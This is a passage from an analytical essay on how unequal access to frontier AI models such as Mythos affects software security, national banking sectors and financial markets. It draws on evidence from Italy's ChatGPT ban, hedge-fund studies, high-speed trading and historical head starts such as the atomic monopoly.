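VulnCheck also counts duplicates, which rose from two in September to more than 1,600 in November, and takes them as a sign that other people are finding the same flaws. That may be right, but Anthropic updates the ledger in occasional large batches, so some of the increase could be earlier duplicates that were recorded late. Some duplicates could also be flaws that Anthropic's own models found twice. I would not estimate a rediscovery rate from these counts.

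The waiting list gives Anthropic a kind of exclusive knowledge. It covers thousands of unrepaired flaws in software used worldwide, and Anthropic withholds the project's name and the type of flaw until the project has fixed it. Each project knows about its own flaws, so they are no longer zero-days, but the software's users are still exposed. An intelligence agency that obtained the full list, by legal order or theft, would have a large stock of usable flaws without searching for any. Faster repairs would make the list less useful to it.

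### From a published repair to an attack

A repair can also help attackers, because it shows them what was wrong. The code for an open-source repair often becomes public before users receive the update, and many users install updates late. Attackers have always been able to exploit this delay, but doing so took time and expertise.

Ament and colleagues gave GLM-5.3 up to 48 hours per version to turn Firefox's published fixes into attacks. It succeeded against all six versions that Mozilla released between 17 September and 26 October, in as little as 12 hours. The attacks cost $1,000 per version, excluding preparation. The researchers spent more than $100,000 on Firefox altogether, and an attacker starting from nothing would have to do some of the same preparatory work.

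The result is strong for Firefox in that period and much weaker for other software. A similar attempt on Chrome failed after about $100,000 of computing. Attacks on the latest Firefox versions needed a second, unpublished flaw, which Mozilla fixed on 27 October after the researchers reported it. The researchers make no claim about whether open-weight models help attackers or defenders more overall.

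A model can also turn repairs to closed software into attacks. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview built eight complete attacks from 21 repairs to the core of Windows, whose source code Microsoft does not publish. In April few attackers had a model that could do this. From late August anyone could download GLM-5.3 and, at least for Firefox, turn a published repair into an attack. A repair that reached users in May or June therefore did more to protect them than the same repair would have in October. This was a real benefit of early access, but foreign users shared it.

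Attackers already exploit some software flaws within a day of disclosure. According to Digital Today, they exploited a flaw in Langflow, an open-source tool for building AI agents, 20 hours after it was disclosed, and one in another program, Marimo, in less than ten hours. Skilled people could perhaps have done this without AI, but an organisation that installs patches once a week could have been too late in either case.

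Users in any country can usually install a patch as soon as the software's maker releases it, whichever country's model found the flaw. But they often differ in whether they have anyone available to install it. A large company has staff who can take a system offline at short notice and bring it back safely, while a small-town clinic often has nobody to do this and may not know which programs its website depends on.

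### Whether early access favours defenders

After the Firefox work, Holley wrote that "Defenders finally have a chance to win, decisively." The reasoning is that a program contains a limited number of flaws, and its maker can use a new model to remove most of them before attackers get anything similar. Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by months, and AISI likewise describes this lag as time for defenders to prepare. If Holley is right, giving software makers early access makes nearly everyone safer, including their foreign customers.

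This works best for an organisation like Mozilla, which controls its own code, pays engineers to repair it and sends updates automatically. It also depends on removing flaws faster than programmers add them. The Firefox count and Anthropic's ledger can't show whether that is happening, because they count the flaws found rather than those that remain. Attackers are known to have used only two of the 442 catalogued flaws that VulnCheck credits to Anthropic. The repairs may have come in time, or few attackers may have wanted to use those flaws anyway.

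Most attacks use known flaws that companies haven't repaired yet, according to Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026), often because they have to test an update first or shut down a system to install it. When a repair is published, attackers learn of another way into any organisation that hasn't installed it. The pessimistic argument is that if one model helps software makers publish more repairs, and another turns those repairs into attacks within days, an organisation that updates twice a year may end up less safe than if nobody had found the flaws.

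That argument holds for organisations that rarely update, but it is easy to overstate for the rest. Installing a Firefox release with 271 fixes takes no longer than installing one with ten, so a small firm with automatic updates can keep up without security staff. The harm falls mainly on old or specialised systems, such as hospital equipment and factory controls, whose owners can't update often or whose makers no longer supply fixes.

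Countries may divide in a similar way. Woodward and Rogoyski warn that models may already find flaws faster than organisations can fix them. A poor country with many outdated systems and few engineers would face attackers using free open-weight models while it waited for permission to use the best defensive ones. But they also note that recent AI-assisted campaigns mostly exploited familiar weaknesses, including default passwords and missing updates. Fixing these doesn't require Mythos, and a government with little money would probably gain more from replacing its oldest systems than from getting Mythos six months earlier.

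Open-weight models help defenders in such countries too, as Fasano and colleagues acknowledge. A ministry that can't get Mythos could search its own code for vulnerabilities with GLM-5.3, if it has someone who can run the model and check the results. Many American town governments and rural hospitals have no such person, so many organisations in the United States would also fall behind if attacks and repairs both became faster.

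## What unequal access changes between national financial sectors

Large banks have staff who can run such a model and check its results, so being refused one matters more to them than to a town government. By late April 2026, several of the largest American banks had Mythos, and no European bank was known to have it. That difference could shift business from one country's banks to another's through better security, lower costs, better decisions or greater trust, though each of these effects depends on conditions that are easy to overlook.

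### Who complained, and about what

On 21 April, *Banking industry scrambles for Anthropic's Mythos as global regulators review risks* (Sims, Azhar and Bautzer, 2026) listed five American banks with access: JPMorgan, Bank of America, Morgan Stanley, Goldman Sachs and Citigroup. The heads of Morgan Stanley and Goldman Sachs had told investors about it, and a person with knowledge of the matter said Citigroup was using Mythos for internal tests. Some banks without Mythos were asking whether JPMorgan had received an advantage, and one source expected the question to reach the US Treasury. Some of these banks were therefore probably American, in which case the complaint was partly about one large bank's edge over its domestic rivals.

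Nagel's complaint, made the same day, was about countries. Bloomberg reported that he objected to leaving the model with a few big US corporations. According to Koranyi, he also called it a "double-edged sword" and wanted authorities to prevent its misuse. These two aims conflict to some extent, because each additional bank with access gives criminals another place to steal the model from. Christian Sewing, the head of Deutsche Bank, Germany's biggest bank, told journalists that everyone was trying to get access but that it was right to limit it for now. His bank was an obvious candidate to suffer the distortion Nagel described, but Sewing was less worried about it than the central bank was.

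A week later Michael Theurer, the Bundesbank's chief supervisor, urged EU authorities to ask Anthropic or the Trump administration for access. According to Becker, he did so because he thought European banks needed the model to protect themselves. They could need it for protection even if American banks never took clients from German ones.

In Britain the mood changed over three months. On 22 April a group convened by the Bank of England said the industry was "prepared" for the risk from Mythos, according to Bloomberg's *UK Banks ‘Prepared’ for Mythos Risk, Industry Group Says* (2026). On 14 July Harriet Rees, chief information officer of Starling Bank and the finance ministry's adviser on AI in banking, said the lack of access to Mythos was a reason for Britain to build its own AI. Seers, in *UK banks' lack of Mythos access a wake-up call*, reported that big British lenders still had no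 date for getting the model. But Anthropic told Seers that it had begun giving Mythos 5 to organisations outside the United States, so the gap was starting to narrow.

### Repairing old core systems first

A bank's core system is the software that keeps its accounts and records its payments. It is often decades old, and few of the people who wrote it still work at the bank. A bank with early access to a frontier model can use it to search this code for flaws before its rivals can.

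As with other private software, this head start is temporary. A rival without the model permanently loses business only if something happens to it in the meantime, such as a breach that drives its clients away. Suppose a large bank has a 2% chance of such a breach each year with the model and a 3% chance without it. Waiting 26 weeks for access then adds half a percentage point to its risk. Among 100 such banks, this would cause half an extra breach on average, and nearly all of them would keep their clients. These rates are invented, but even if the difference between them were three times as large, a country's lasting loss would come from one or two bad breaches rather than a small loss at every bank.

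In November the European Central Bank (ECB) reported cyber and IT deficiencies at 92% of the lenders in its annual review, and nearly three-quarters received poor scores, according to Walker (2026), in *ECB finds cyber and ICT weaknesses at most EU banks*. The review doesn't show that American banks are better, and lack of access to frontier AI doesn't explain weaknesses that are years old. Banks that have left known problems open for two years don't need Mythos to find more. In her July letter to bank chief executives, Buch (2026), in *Addressing AI-enabled cybersecurity threats*, told them to fix without delay what earlier inspections and a 2024 stress test had already found.

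Banks without access also expected to benefit from others' use of Mythos. According to teiss' *German banks examine risks of Anthropic's Mythos with authorities*, Kolja Gabriel of the German Banking Association said in April that IT security firms were using Mythos to close flaws and that the association expected a series of software updates soon. Those updates would not cover the banks' own core systems.

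### Attackers who move to less protected banks

When one bank uses a frontier AI model to improve its defences, criminals may attack another bank instead. This displacement would make the second bank worse off than if nobody had received the model.

A criminal gang's expected profit from an attack is roughly $pL-c$, where $p$ is the chance of success, $L$ the amount it could steal and $c$ the cost of trying. In this invented example, only bank A has the model.

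| | A before repairs | A after repairs | B throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount at stake | $10 million | $10 million | $5 million |
| Chance of success | 4% | 2% | 5% |
| Cost of the attack | $50,000 | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Expected profit | $350,000 | $150,000 | $200,000 |

A gang with only enough people for one attack targets A before the repairs and B afterward. But a gang with enough people to attack both does so before and after the repairs, because both attacks are profitable throughout, so B's risk doesn't change.

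AI pushes criminals towards the second case. The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), the EU body that monitors threats to the whole financial system, expects frontier models to let attackers hit many institutions at once. If attacks become cheap enough, attackers no longer have to choose between banks, so one bank's better defences divert fewer attackers to other banks. Spies often don't switch targets either, because they want information from a particular bank.

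Displacement should also fade once B gets an equal model and makes its own repairs. It could last longer if the gang used the time before then to hide inside B's systems or learn how B's staff approve large transfers.

*Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective* (ESRB, 2026) describes a hypothetical scenario that is the closest thing to a forecast. Criminals attack smaller banks, investment firms and cryptocurrency companies with weak security. Frightened customers of small EU banks then move their deposits, mostly to larger EU banks, while some money moves from EU non-bank firms to similar firms abroad. Among banks, the main winners are therefore large European ones. Attacks can also shift to easier targets within the same country. American community banks could not apply for Mythos until October either, so a criminal looking for an easy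 target that summer could have found one in the United States.

### Cheaper software, compliance and fraud detection

A bank that uses AI to write software or check transactions more cheaply could charge less or keep the savings as profit. For this kind of work, foreign banks waited only about two weeks for GPT-5.5 and nine for Fable 5.

If an American bank cuts its software costs by $100 million a year and a German rival makes the same cut nine weeks later, the American bank gains a one-time advantage of about $17 million. A permanent difference in costs would have to come from one bank using the model better once both have it.

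According to Digital Watch's *AI investment reshapes euro area markets and financial systems*, euro-area banks use AI widely for fraud detection, marketing, chatbots and credit scoring. They mostly develop their own tools but rely on specialist suppliers for cyber security and regulatory reporting. In those two areas, a bank's own access to Mythos matters less than its supplier's, and a supplier with access can serve banks in several countries.

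Security costs may create a wider gap between large and small banks than between countries. The ESRB points out that some of these costs are fixed, including licences for defensive tools, specialist staff and dealings with regulators. A small bank has to spread them over fewer customers, whatever country it is in.

Spending figures would be easy to misread, because a bank with early access may at first spend more than a bank without it, having found more flaws to repair. Figures on AI adoption are also hard to compare between countries. About 20% of EU enterprises of all kinds used AI in 2025, up about 6.5 percentage points in a year, but an ECB study warned that surveys differ in their definitions and in the firms they cover, according to EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026).

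### Better trading and credit decisions

Sims and colleagues describe Mythos being used for security work and internal tests, not for trading or lending. A trading advantage would also be hard to count as a national one, because when a New York bank predicts a price better than others, it often profits at the expense of another American institution.

Unequal access could have longer-lasting effects in lending. Suppose two banks each receive 500 loan applications, and 25 applicants at each bank will default. Bank A's new model identifies 15 of its 25. Bank A refuses them, and they borrow from bank B. A's default rate falls from 5% to about 2%, while B's rises to nearly 8%. If the loans run for five years, B will still be losing money on them long after it gets the same model.

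This requires the two banks to compete for the same borrowers. American and European banks do compete to lend to large companies, but seldom to small local businesses. The model must also predict defaults better than the credit scoring B already uses, and skill at finding software flaws is not evidence that it can.

In the ESRB's second scenario, the intelligence services of a few powerful states use restricted models to enter most large EU banks within three months. Commercial secrets reach banks outside the EU, which use them to win tenders and anticipate their rivals' plans, and EU banks lose market share over the years. Such a gain could outlast the period of early access, but the scenario depends on a government passing stolen secrets to private banks, and the ESRB does not estimate how likely the scenario is.

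### Confidence of clients, insurers and supervisors

The ESRB also warns that a systematic lack of defensive tools could weaken confidence in the EU's financial system, raise its funding costs and send business elsewhere. If large depositors think that Mythos makes American banks safer, they may move their money there even if it doesn't. Even a small loss of confidence would be expensive, since paying an extra 0.05 percentage points on €100 billion of funding costs €50 million a year.

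Clients would move to banks that have the model only if they knew which banks those were and cared enough to switch. The White House doesn't publish its list of banks with access. A company can transfer a deposit in a day, but changing its main bank takes much longer, so a lasting shift probably requires clients to still doubt European banks after those banks get the model.

Morgan Stanley and Goldman Sachs confirmed to investors on earnings calls that they had access. The ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026), published in November, describes euro-area banks as having ample liquidity and robust profits. Its section on their funding costs gives draining liquidity, not unequal access to AI, as the reason those costs could rise. This is evidence against a large loss of confidence, but averages for a whole banking sector could hide a small one.

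Insurers could charge banks with access to Mythos less for cyber cover, but the price difference would last only if insurers kept rewarding early access after other banks had caught up. Insurers have more reason to look at how quickly a bank installs patches, since slow patching leads to claims whichever model found the flaw.

Supervisors have so far made the same demands of banks with and without access. Buch, who chairs the ECB's supervisory board, sent her letter on 7 July to all the large banks the ECB supervises directly. Each had to submit an action plan by 31 October. The urgent tasks were to speed up repairs, detect attacks better and check outside suppliers. Longer-term tasks included replacing outdated systems. Buch wrote that AI tools could help search for flaws, subject to human oversight, but she didn't require banks to obtain a restricted model. To free up staff, the ECB postponed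 its annual IT questionnaire from September to February.

On the same day, the ESRB published a formal warning. Its board had raised its assessment of systemic cyber risk from "elevated" in March to "severe" in June (ESRB, 2026). The ECB returned to unequal access on 16 November in a study, *Decoding the cyber-AI nexus* (Wendelborn, 2026). The study found that even banks with strong security face risks from unequal access, according to EconoTimes' *ECB says AI could give cyberattackers an advantage over banks* (2026). This finding concerns danger to banks and doesn't establish that American banks gain business. The ECB is now reviewing euro-area banks' action plans, according to EconoTimes' *ECB Reviews Euro-Area Banks’ Plans for Frontier AI Cyber Risks* (2026).

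Supervisors may not be well equipped to judge what a bank has achieved with a model. In a survey by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, only two in ten regulators reported advanced use of AI, and financial firms were adopting it at more than twice the rate of their supervisors, according to Reuters' *Global regulators trail banks in AI as Mythos raises oversight concerns* (2026).

### How a failure abroad returns home

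The main argument against national advantage in banking is that American banks depend on foreign banks being able to operate. If an attack shuts down a Frankfurt bank at noon, that bank can't send the dollars it owes a New York bank that afternoon, so the New York bank has to borrow to make its own payments. If several large banks have to do this, short-term borrowing becomes more expensive for everyone, including banks that weren't attacked.

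Shared suppliers create a second link. The ESRB notes that financial institutions often run the same or very similar technology, so one flaw can expose many of them at once. In July 2024, a faulty update from the American security company CrowdStrike cost Fortune 500 companies more than $5 billion, by estimates the ESRB cites.

On 28 August, Andrew Bailey wrote to the G20's finance ministers and central bank governors as chair of the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates national financial authorities (Vasques, 2026, *New AI models pose growing threat to the global economy, Bailey warns*). He said the risks of frontier AI "will not respect national borders" (quoted in Roland, 2026, *AI models pose cyber risks that can threaten financial stability*). He asked governments to support safe and responsible release of the models, and financial firms to make sure they could recover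 from attacks (FSB, 2026). He also warned that many countries have no system for managing the deployment of advanced models, Seers reported. As governor of the Bank of England, Bailey had an interest in wider access for British banks, but the cross-border links he described are real.

These links reduce what American banks gain in absolute terms, but they don't necessarily remove the relative advantage. Suppose an attack costs German banks $500 million directly and American banks $100 million through missed payments and market disruption. American banks then win business from the German banks that is worth $50 million in profit. American banks end up $50 million worse off and German banks $550 million worse off, so the American relative advantage is $500 million. The US Treasury should still prefer that the attack had never happened, though an individual American bank might not if it won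 most of the new business and bore little of the loss.

The argument is strongest for clearing houses, payment systems and the largest banks, because other institutions can't easily replace them. It is weaker for small savings banks, since a breach at one would hardly affect New York's financial sector.

American banks also operate inside Europe. Buch's order covers the European units of JPMorganChase, Goldman, Citi and Morgan Stanley, according to *ECB tells banks* (Pape, 2026). A breach at a Frankfurt unit would cost its American parent money, which gives the United States a stake in Europe's financial safety. But if the unit runs code that its parent has already repaired in New York, it is better protected than a German competitor, and some of the American banks' advantage extends into Europe.

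### The comparison that would settle it

The ESRB report, Buch's letter and the Reuters reports on which banks had Mythos show what officials and bankers feared, but not whether business moved. None of them compares share prices, incidents, spending or market share at banks with and without access. A useful test would follow the same banks before and after access began.

Simply comparing American banks with European ones would not isolate the effect of unequal access, because Europe's economy also faced an energy shock and rising bond yields in 2026. Three narrower comparisons would be better.

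| Banks to compare | What they share | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Large US banks with and without access in April | Country and currency | Anthropic may have chosen banks with better security |
| US-owned and British-owned banks in Britain | British rules and customers | Very few banks had access |
| European units of US banks and their local rivals | ECB supervision | They often do different kinds of business |

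For each outcome $Y$, such as serious incidents per 100 banks, the researcher would calculate

$$(Y_{\text{access, after}}-Y_{\text{access, before}})-(Y_{\text{none, after}}-Y_{\text{none, before}}).$$

Suppose both groups had 20 incidents in the six months before April, and in the next six months the banks with access had 14 and the others had 24. The difference between the two changes is −10, which is a fair measure of the relative advantage if other conditions changed equally for both groups. But access may have prevented fewer than ten incidents, because criminals may have moved some attacks from banks with access to the others, causing some of the four extra incidents there. To separate this displacement from a general rise in attacks, the researcher would need a third group of banks that criminals were unlikely to attack in place of those with Mythos.

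Share prices would give a quicker but less precise answer. If investors valued access, a bank's shares should have risen relative to other banks' when its access became public, and fallen when Anthropic withdrew the model on 12 June. The starting date differs between banks, since JPMorgan's access was public on 7 April and other banks' access emerged only later that month. The effect might also be too small to detect. A $1 billion benefit to a bank valued at $500 billion would raise its share price by only 0.2%, less than it often moves on an ordinary day.

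Market share would take longest to show an effect, because clients change banks slowly. Incident reports are more promising, and the ECB is unusually well placed to use them because it supervises both the European banks that had to wait for access and the European units of four American groups that didn't. It would only need to ask each bank when it first used Mythos and on which systems.

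## Evidence from financial markets on early information and early tools

Nobody has yet made such a comparison for Mythos, but economists have studied older cases in which some people had a tool or a piece of news before others did. Italy lost ChatGPT for four weeks, some hedge funds adopted it sooner than others, and some traders paid to see news seconds or milliseconds before their competitors. In most of these cases earlier access gave a real advantage, and whether it lasted depended mainly on whether the same people could be first again.

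### Italy's four weeks without ChatGPT

On 31 March 2023 Italy's data protection authority restricted ChatGPT over privacy concerns, and OpenAI blocked Italian internet addresses until 28 April. The ban was unusually close to an experiment in which one country loses access, because it was unexpected, was unrelated to Italian firms' performance, and left the tool available in the rest of Europe.

*Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) compared the share prices of 228 Italian listed firms with those of 228 firms elsewhere in Europe of similar size, profitability and industry. It separated the industries where ChatGPT could help with most tasks, such as information and professional services, from the others. During Italy's ChatGPT ban, firms in these exposed industries beat other firms by 4.7 percentage points elsewhere in Europe but trailed them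 by about 4 points in Italy. The exposed Italian firms therefore did 8.7 points worse than the comparison predicted, and more than half of this estimated loss was a rise they missed.

The effect is too large to be the value of one month's lost work. If a firm is priced at 20 times its yearly profit, losing an entire month's profit would reduce its value by only about 0.4%. Investors may have feared that Italy would keep restricting AI, which would also explain why the exposed shares did not rebound in the two months after ChatGPT came back. Or the estimate may partly reflect something else that affected these firms that month, although the researchers found no similar pattern when Moody's lowered its outlook for Italy's debt in 2022.

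The researchers found no significant effect across the whole Italian stock market. Small and young firms did about 7 points worse than large and old ones, and the researchers suggest that the ban protected established companies from smaller rivals that would have used ChatGPT to catch up. The main comparison also leaves out banks and insurers, partly because European financial markets were unstable that spring. The study is therefore weak evidence of a national loss and provides no direct evidence about banks.

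The results on financial analysts, who forecast companies' earnings, are more useful here. Bertomeu and colleagues compared analysts in Italy with analysts abroad who covered the same Italian companies, so any change in the companies affected both groups. During the ban, analysts in Italy became about 11% less likely than those abroad to issue a forecast in a given month. The version published two years later, *The impact of generative AI on information processing* (2025), adds that text detectors found less AI use by the analysts in Italy and that forecasts became less accurate. Its abstract reports these results but not the share returns.

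### What happened to Italian programmers

The evidence on programmers changed a great deal as researchers collected more. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, tracked more than 8,000 users of GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, in Italy, Austria and France. In the first two working days of Italy's ban on ChatGPT, Italian users who listed an employer or other organisation were about 50% less likely to release a finished version of a program, but they returned to normal within days. The typical chance of a release on any day was only 2.4%, so the drop was about 1.2 percentage points. Broader measures of output did not change significantly.

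A year later the same economists replaced that paper with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024), which covered more than 36,000 people and added Spain to the comparison. It found no significant change in overall output, though Italian users resolved fewer reported problems in their code. But less experienced programmers were about 10% more likely to do some productive work on each of the first two working days without ChatGPT, and project owners accepted more of their proposed changes. The likely reason is that ChatGPT often gave wrong answers to programming questions in 2023, and beginners had trouble spotting them.

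*Beyond Code* (2025) instead found that Italian users' productivity fell by 8.7% immediately after the ban, coincidentally the same number as in the share-price study. The studies use different samples and measures of output, and they don't support a single estimate of how a month without ChatGPT affected Italian programmers' productivity.

Italians could also get around the ban. Google searches for virtual private networks (VPNs), which make a user appear to be in another country, jumped in the following days, as did use of Tor, which hides a user's location. GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant built on OpenAI's technology, stayed available. Many employers forbid VPNs on work computers, so the ban probably affected people in large organisations more than freelancers.

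The Italian studies probably understate what a country loses when it can't use the best model for a task that other models do badly. One reason is that Anthropic vetted each organisation before giving it access to Mythos in 2026, so a German bank couldn't get the model by disguising its location. Another is that modern models make far fewer programming mistakes than the ChatGPT of 2023.

### Hedge funds that started early

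Hedge funds, lightly regulated investment funds for wealthy and professional investors, could use the same public ChatGPT as everyone else. In *Generative AI and Asset Management*, Sheng, Sun and colleagues (2025) inferred which of 644 fund companies were using it. They had ChatGPT read transcripts of companies' calls with investors and answer 14 questions, such as whether the company expected to hire. If the answers helped explain a fund company's trades beyond what ordinary financial data could, they treated it as relying on AI.

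*Generative AI and Asset Management* reports that funds in the top quarter for reliance on generative AI returned 2% to 4% more a year, after adjusting for risk, than funds in the bottom quarter. An earlier version put the difference at 3% to 5%. The method can mistake a fund for an AI user if it reaches the same conclusions by other means. But the researchers estimate that this happens for only about 2% of funds, and a survey of fund managers showed similar growth in AI use.

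Other investment companies also used AI but gained little or nothing. Among hedge funds, those that had hired AI specialists before ChatGPT came out gained about five times as much as the others from the same increase in reliance on AI. Nobody in this study had exclusive access, so the difference came from how well the funds could put AI to use.

AI-reliant funds' advantage over other investors seems to have faded as more funds adopted generative AI. The evidence is the bid-ask spread, the gap between the prices at which dealers will buy and sell a share. Dealers widen it when they fear trading with someone who knows more than they do. In 2022, when about 21% of hedge funds used generative AI, spreads were wider for shares that AI-reliant funds traded heavily, especially on days when companies reported earnings. By 2024, when nearly 60% of funds used it, Sheng and colleagues found no such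 effect on earnings days.

Spreads on Italian shares also widened during the ban, most for companies with few foreign shareholders. In both cases, trading became more expensive while investors who had the tool were trading with others who didn't, even though one case began with some investors gaining access and the other with some losing it.

### Whether the gain shrinks as others adopt

The nearest thing to a test of exclusive access to a better model comes from Lopez-Lira and Tang (2023), in *Can ChatGPT Forecast Stock Price Movements?*, a paper they last revised in October 2025. They had language models judge whether headlines about 4,123 American companies were good or bad news, then simulated buying the shares with good news and selling those with bad news. They measured success with the Sharpe ratio,

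$$\frac{\text{average return}-\text{return on a safe asset}}{\text{standard deviation of returns}},$$

which rewards high returns and penalises erratic ones. From October 2021 to May 2024, the strategy scored 2.97 with GPT-4 and 1.66 with the older GPT-3.5. An investor with the better model would therefore have had a considerable edge over one with its predecessor, at least before trading costs. Those costs are high enough that only traders who pay very little per trade, such as market makers, could have made money this way.

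| Period | Sharpe ratio of the GPT-4 strategy | Hedge funds using generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| October to December 2021 | 6.54 | Very few |
| 2022 | 3.68 | 21% |
| 2023 | 2.33 | Over 40% |
| January to May 2024 | 1.22 | Close to 60% for the year |

OpenAI did not release GPT-4 until March 2023, so the first two rows show what someone would have earned with a model that nobody else could use. Profits then fell as AI spread, which is consistent with more investors acting on the same news. But the largest drop, from 6.54 to 3.68, came mostly before ChatGPT's public release in November 2022, so adoption can't explain much of it. The first figure also covers a single quarter, which could easily have been a lucky one. Lopez-Lira and Tang call the evidence suggestive.

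Evidence from a longer period supports the same conclusion. *The Growth and Performance of Artificial Intelligence in Asset Management* (Chen, Sialm and Xu, 2026) follows American hedge funds from 2005 to 2024, so it mostly covers older kinds of machine learning. According to NBER's summary, *Artificial Intelligence and Hedge Fund Investing* (2026), before 2017 funds whose strategies used AI beat other funds by about half a percentage point a month. After that, the difference was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Funds that had adopted AI early also lost their advantage.

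That result counts against the idea that early users learn so much that they stay ahead. It also shows how slowly an edge can fade when others are free to copy it. The decline was about 0.06 points a year, so at that pace a half-point edge would take roughly eight years to disappear. The spread effect that Sheng and colleagues measured disappeared in about two years, probably because ChatGPT was much easier to adopt than earlier machine learning.

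The average correlation between the AI funds' returns was only 0.021, against 0.124 among other funds, so simple crowding into the same trades doesn't seem to explain the decline. The risk of crowding may be higher when investors all consult the same chatbot. *Large Language Models, Price Discovery, and the Limits to Adoption*, an unpublished draft, finds that share prices reflected information more efficiently after ChatGPT's launch, but that this benefit peaked after about ten and a half months. It attributes the peak to users increasingly making the same mistakes.

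### Trading when ChatGPT went down

Sudden ChatGPT outages let researchers test whether investors depend on it. Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2025), in *Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?*, found eight major outages during American trading hours between February and August 2023, lasting from 18 minutes to about four hours. Trading volume fell significantly during these outages. Two articles from the economists' university give different figures for the drop, about 10% in Chong's *Generative AI and the stock market* and about 6% in Lee's *Accounting for AI in the stock market*.

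The drop started around half an hour into an outage, which suggests that people were using ChatGPT to read and think rather than to place orders. It was larger for companies with recent news and for companies whose shares were held by institutions that trade often. So professional investors were relying on ChatGPT within three to nine months of its launch, much faster than most government agencies adopted Mythos.

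Small investors used generative AI too. *GenAI-Induced Retail Herding* finds that their trading volume fell by 5.6% during outages. It is unclear whether small investors or institutions gain more. Cheng and colleagues find the strongest response among institutions, while the draft on the limits to adoption finds that small investors' trading profits improved relative to institutions'.

An outage cuts off users in Milan and New York at the same time, so these studies measure how much investors use the tool and can't show what one country gains when another lacks it.

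### News that reached some traders first

Until 1866, news of cotton prices in Liverpool took about ten days to reach New York by steamship. New York merchants decided how much cotton to send to Britain based on prices that might have changed twice since. Then the transatlantic telegraph cut the delay to about a day. Steinwender (2018), in *Real Effects of Information Frictions*, used newspapers to reconstruct what the merchants knew each day. She found that the price gap between the two cities shrank and became steadier, while exports grew and followed British demand more closely.

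American exporters and British mills both gained from the transatlantic cable, so either country's relative advantage was probably much smaller than the total benefit. A trader who had profited from letters carried by the fastest ship would have lost that edge once competitors could read the same prices by cable.

In the second case, a supplier sold the head start. From 2007 to mid-2013, Thomson Reuters released the University of Michigan's survey of consumer confidence to a few high-speed traders two seconds before its other paying clients. In *Early Peek Advantage?*, Hu, Pan and Wang (2017) studied trading in futures on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. Prices fully adjusted within 200 milliseconds of the early release, a tenth of the exclusive window. The early traders were competing with one another, and the fastest used up the opportunity to profit. Investors who received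 the survey two seconds later traded at prices that already reflected it.

Similarly, if several American banks used a new model to trade on the same kind of news, they would probably compete away most of the profit among themselves, whether or not foreign banks had the model. Security work is different, because one bank's repairs to its own software don't reduce the benefit another bank gets from repairing its own.

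The early traders gained an advantage from every survey for six years, until Thomson Reuters suspended the early release in July 2013 under pressure from New York's attorney general. Their knowledge of earlier surveys did not give them early access to later ones.

High-speed traders can also renew an advantage without anyone's permission. Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, studied two investments that track the S&P 500, one traded in Chicago and the other in New York. When the price moves in one city, traders can briefly profit by buying in the cheaper market and selling in the more expensive one. The median duration of these opportunities fell from 97 milliseconds in 2005 to 7 milliseconds in 2011, but the typical profit per opportunity hardly changed.

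Competition made traders faster but did not reduce the profit from being first. Each price movement started a new race, and the fastest trader took the profit even if the next was only a millisecond behind. Staying first was expensive. One company spent about $300 million on a straighter cable between Chicago and New York that cut the round trip by three milliseconds, and microwave links were soon faster.

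### One-off and renewed advantages

Traders with a better tool, such as GPT-4 for reading headlines, can profit from it while others lack it, but their advantage fades once others use the tool well. The advantage of being first, as in high-speed trading, can last even when everyone has similar equipment, provided that new opportunities keep appearing and each goes mainly to whoever arrives first.

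Most uses of AI in a bank, such as writing compliance software more cheaply, don't meet the second condition, because a bank that starts later saves just as much from then on. Turning published security patches into attacks is closer to a speed race, because a new race starts with each patch. An attacker with a better model may win each race by a few hours, even against users who will have that model next month.

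A tool can also give a renewed advantage if the same country gets every new version first. Let $w$ be the time by which foreign users trail and $m$ the time between new models. If each model is better than the last, the share of the time that the leading country's users have a better one is

$$\min\left(1,\frac{w}{m}\right).$$

In 2026 foreign customers waited 16 days for a model comparable to Mythos Preview for most work. SemiAnalysis found that OpenAI and Anthropic together released a new model every 51 days. If the 16-day wait applied to every release, American users would be ahead about 31% of the time. If the newest model were worth an extra $1 million a day to American banks, they would gain about $115 million each year, and that amount would not grow. But if foreigners waited 26 weeks each time, as most foreign banks did for Mythos itself, they would always be three or four models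 behind.

Real improvements on any one task come less often than the 51-day average implies, so the 26-week case may be closer to one or two models behind. The financial evidence suggests that such a gap can be worth money, since GPT-4 did much better than GPT-3.5 on the same headlines, but it doesn't show that the gap stays valuable. By 2024 even GPT-4's simulated profits were much smaller, and the value of being one model ahead could also fall if older models become good enough.

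### From firms to countries

Italy's ban on ChatGPT shows why firms' gains and losses can't simply be added up into a national figure. Some exposed firms lost value, others may have gained from weaker competition, and the market as a whole did not move measurably. Part of a hedge fund's extra return likewise comes from other investors in the same country.

The comparison of analysts applies better to national advantage because it separates people by the country they work in and holds the companies constant. Analysts without the tool did less than foreign analysts who still had it. But an Italian investor could read a London analyst's forecast, so Italy's analysts lost more than its investors did. A country can often import the results of work it can't do itself, but it can't do this for secret work, such as searching its own military networks for flaws, unless it lets foreigners in.

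A recurring advantage is also harder to end between countries than between traders. A state official was able to stop the early sale of the Michigan survey because the buyers and seller were subject to American law, but no authority can order the United States to give foreigners a new model on the same day as Americans. As long as American developers lead and the US government favors domestic users, the advantage could return with each release, and a foreign bank's best hope of ending it would be an equally capable model from another country.

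## Past national head starts in weapons, codes and machinery, and how long they lasted

Most of the famous national leads of the past also ended when rivals developed their own versions, though this usually took years rather than months. These cases are the best available test of the fourth premise, that the gain outlasts the gap in access. Some leaders kept most of their gain for decades after rivals caught up, but others had gained almost nothing by the time that happened.

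### The American atomic monopoly

The United States was the only country with atomic weapons for just over four years, from its first test on 16 July 1945 until the first Soviet test on 29 August 1949. Almost everyone in Washington had expected the monopoly to last longer. *How Long Until Armageddon?* (Gordin) and *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) collect the forecasts.

| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Expected first Soviet bomb |
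|---|---|---|
| Leo Szilard, physicist | October 1945 | 1951 |
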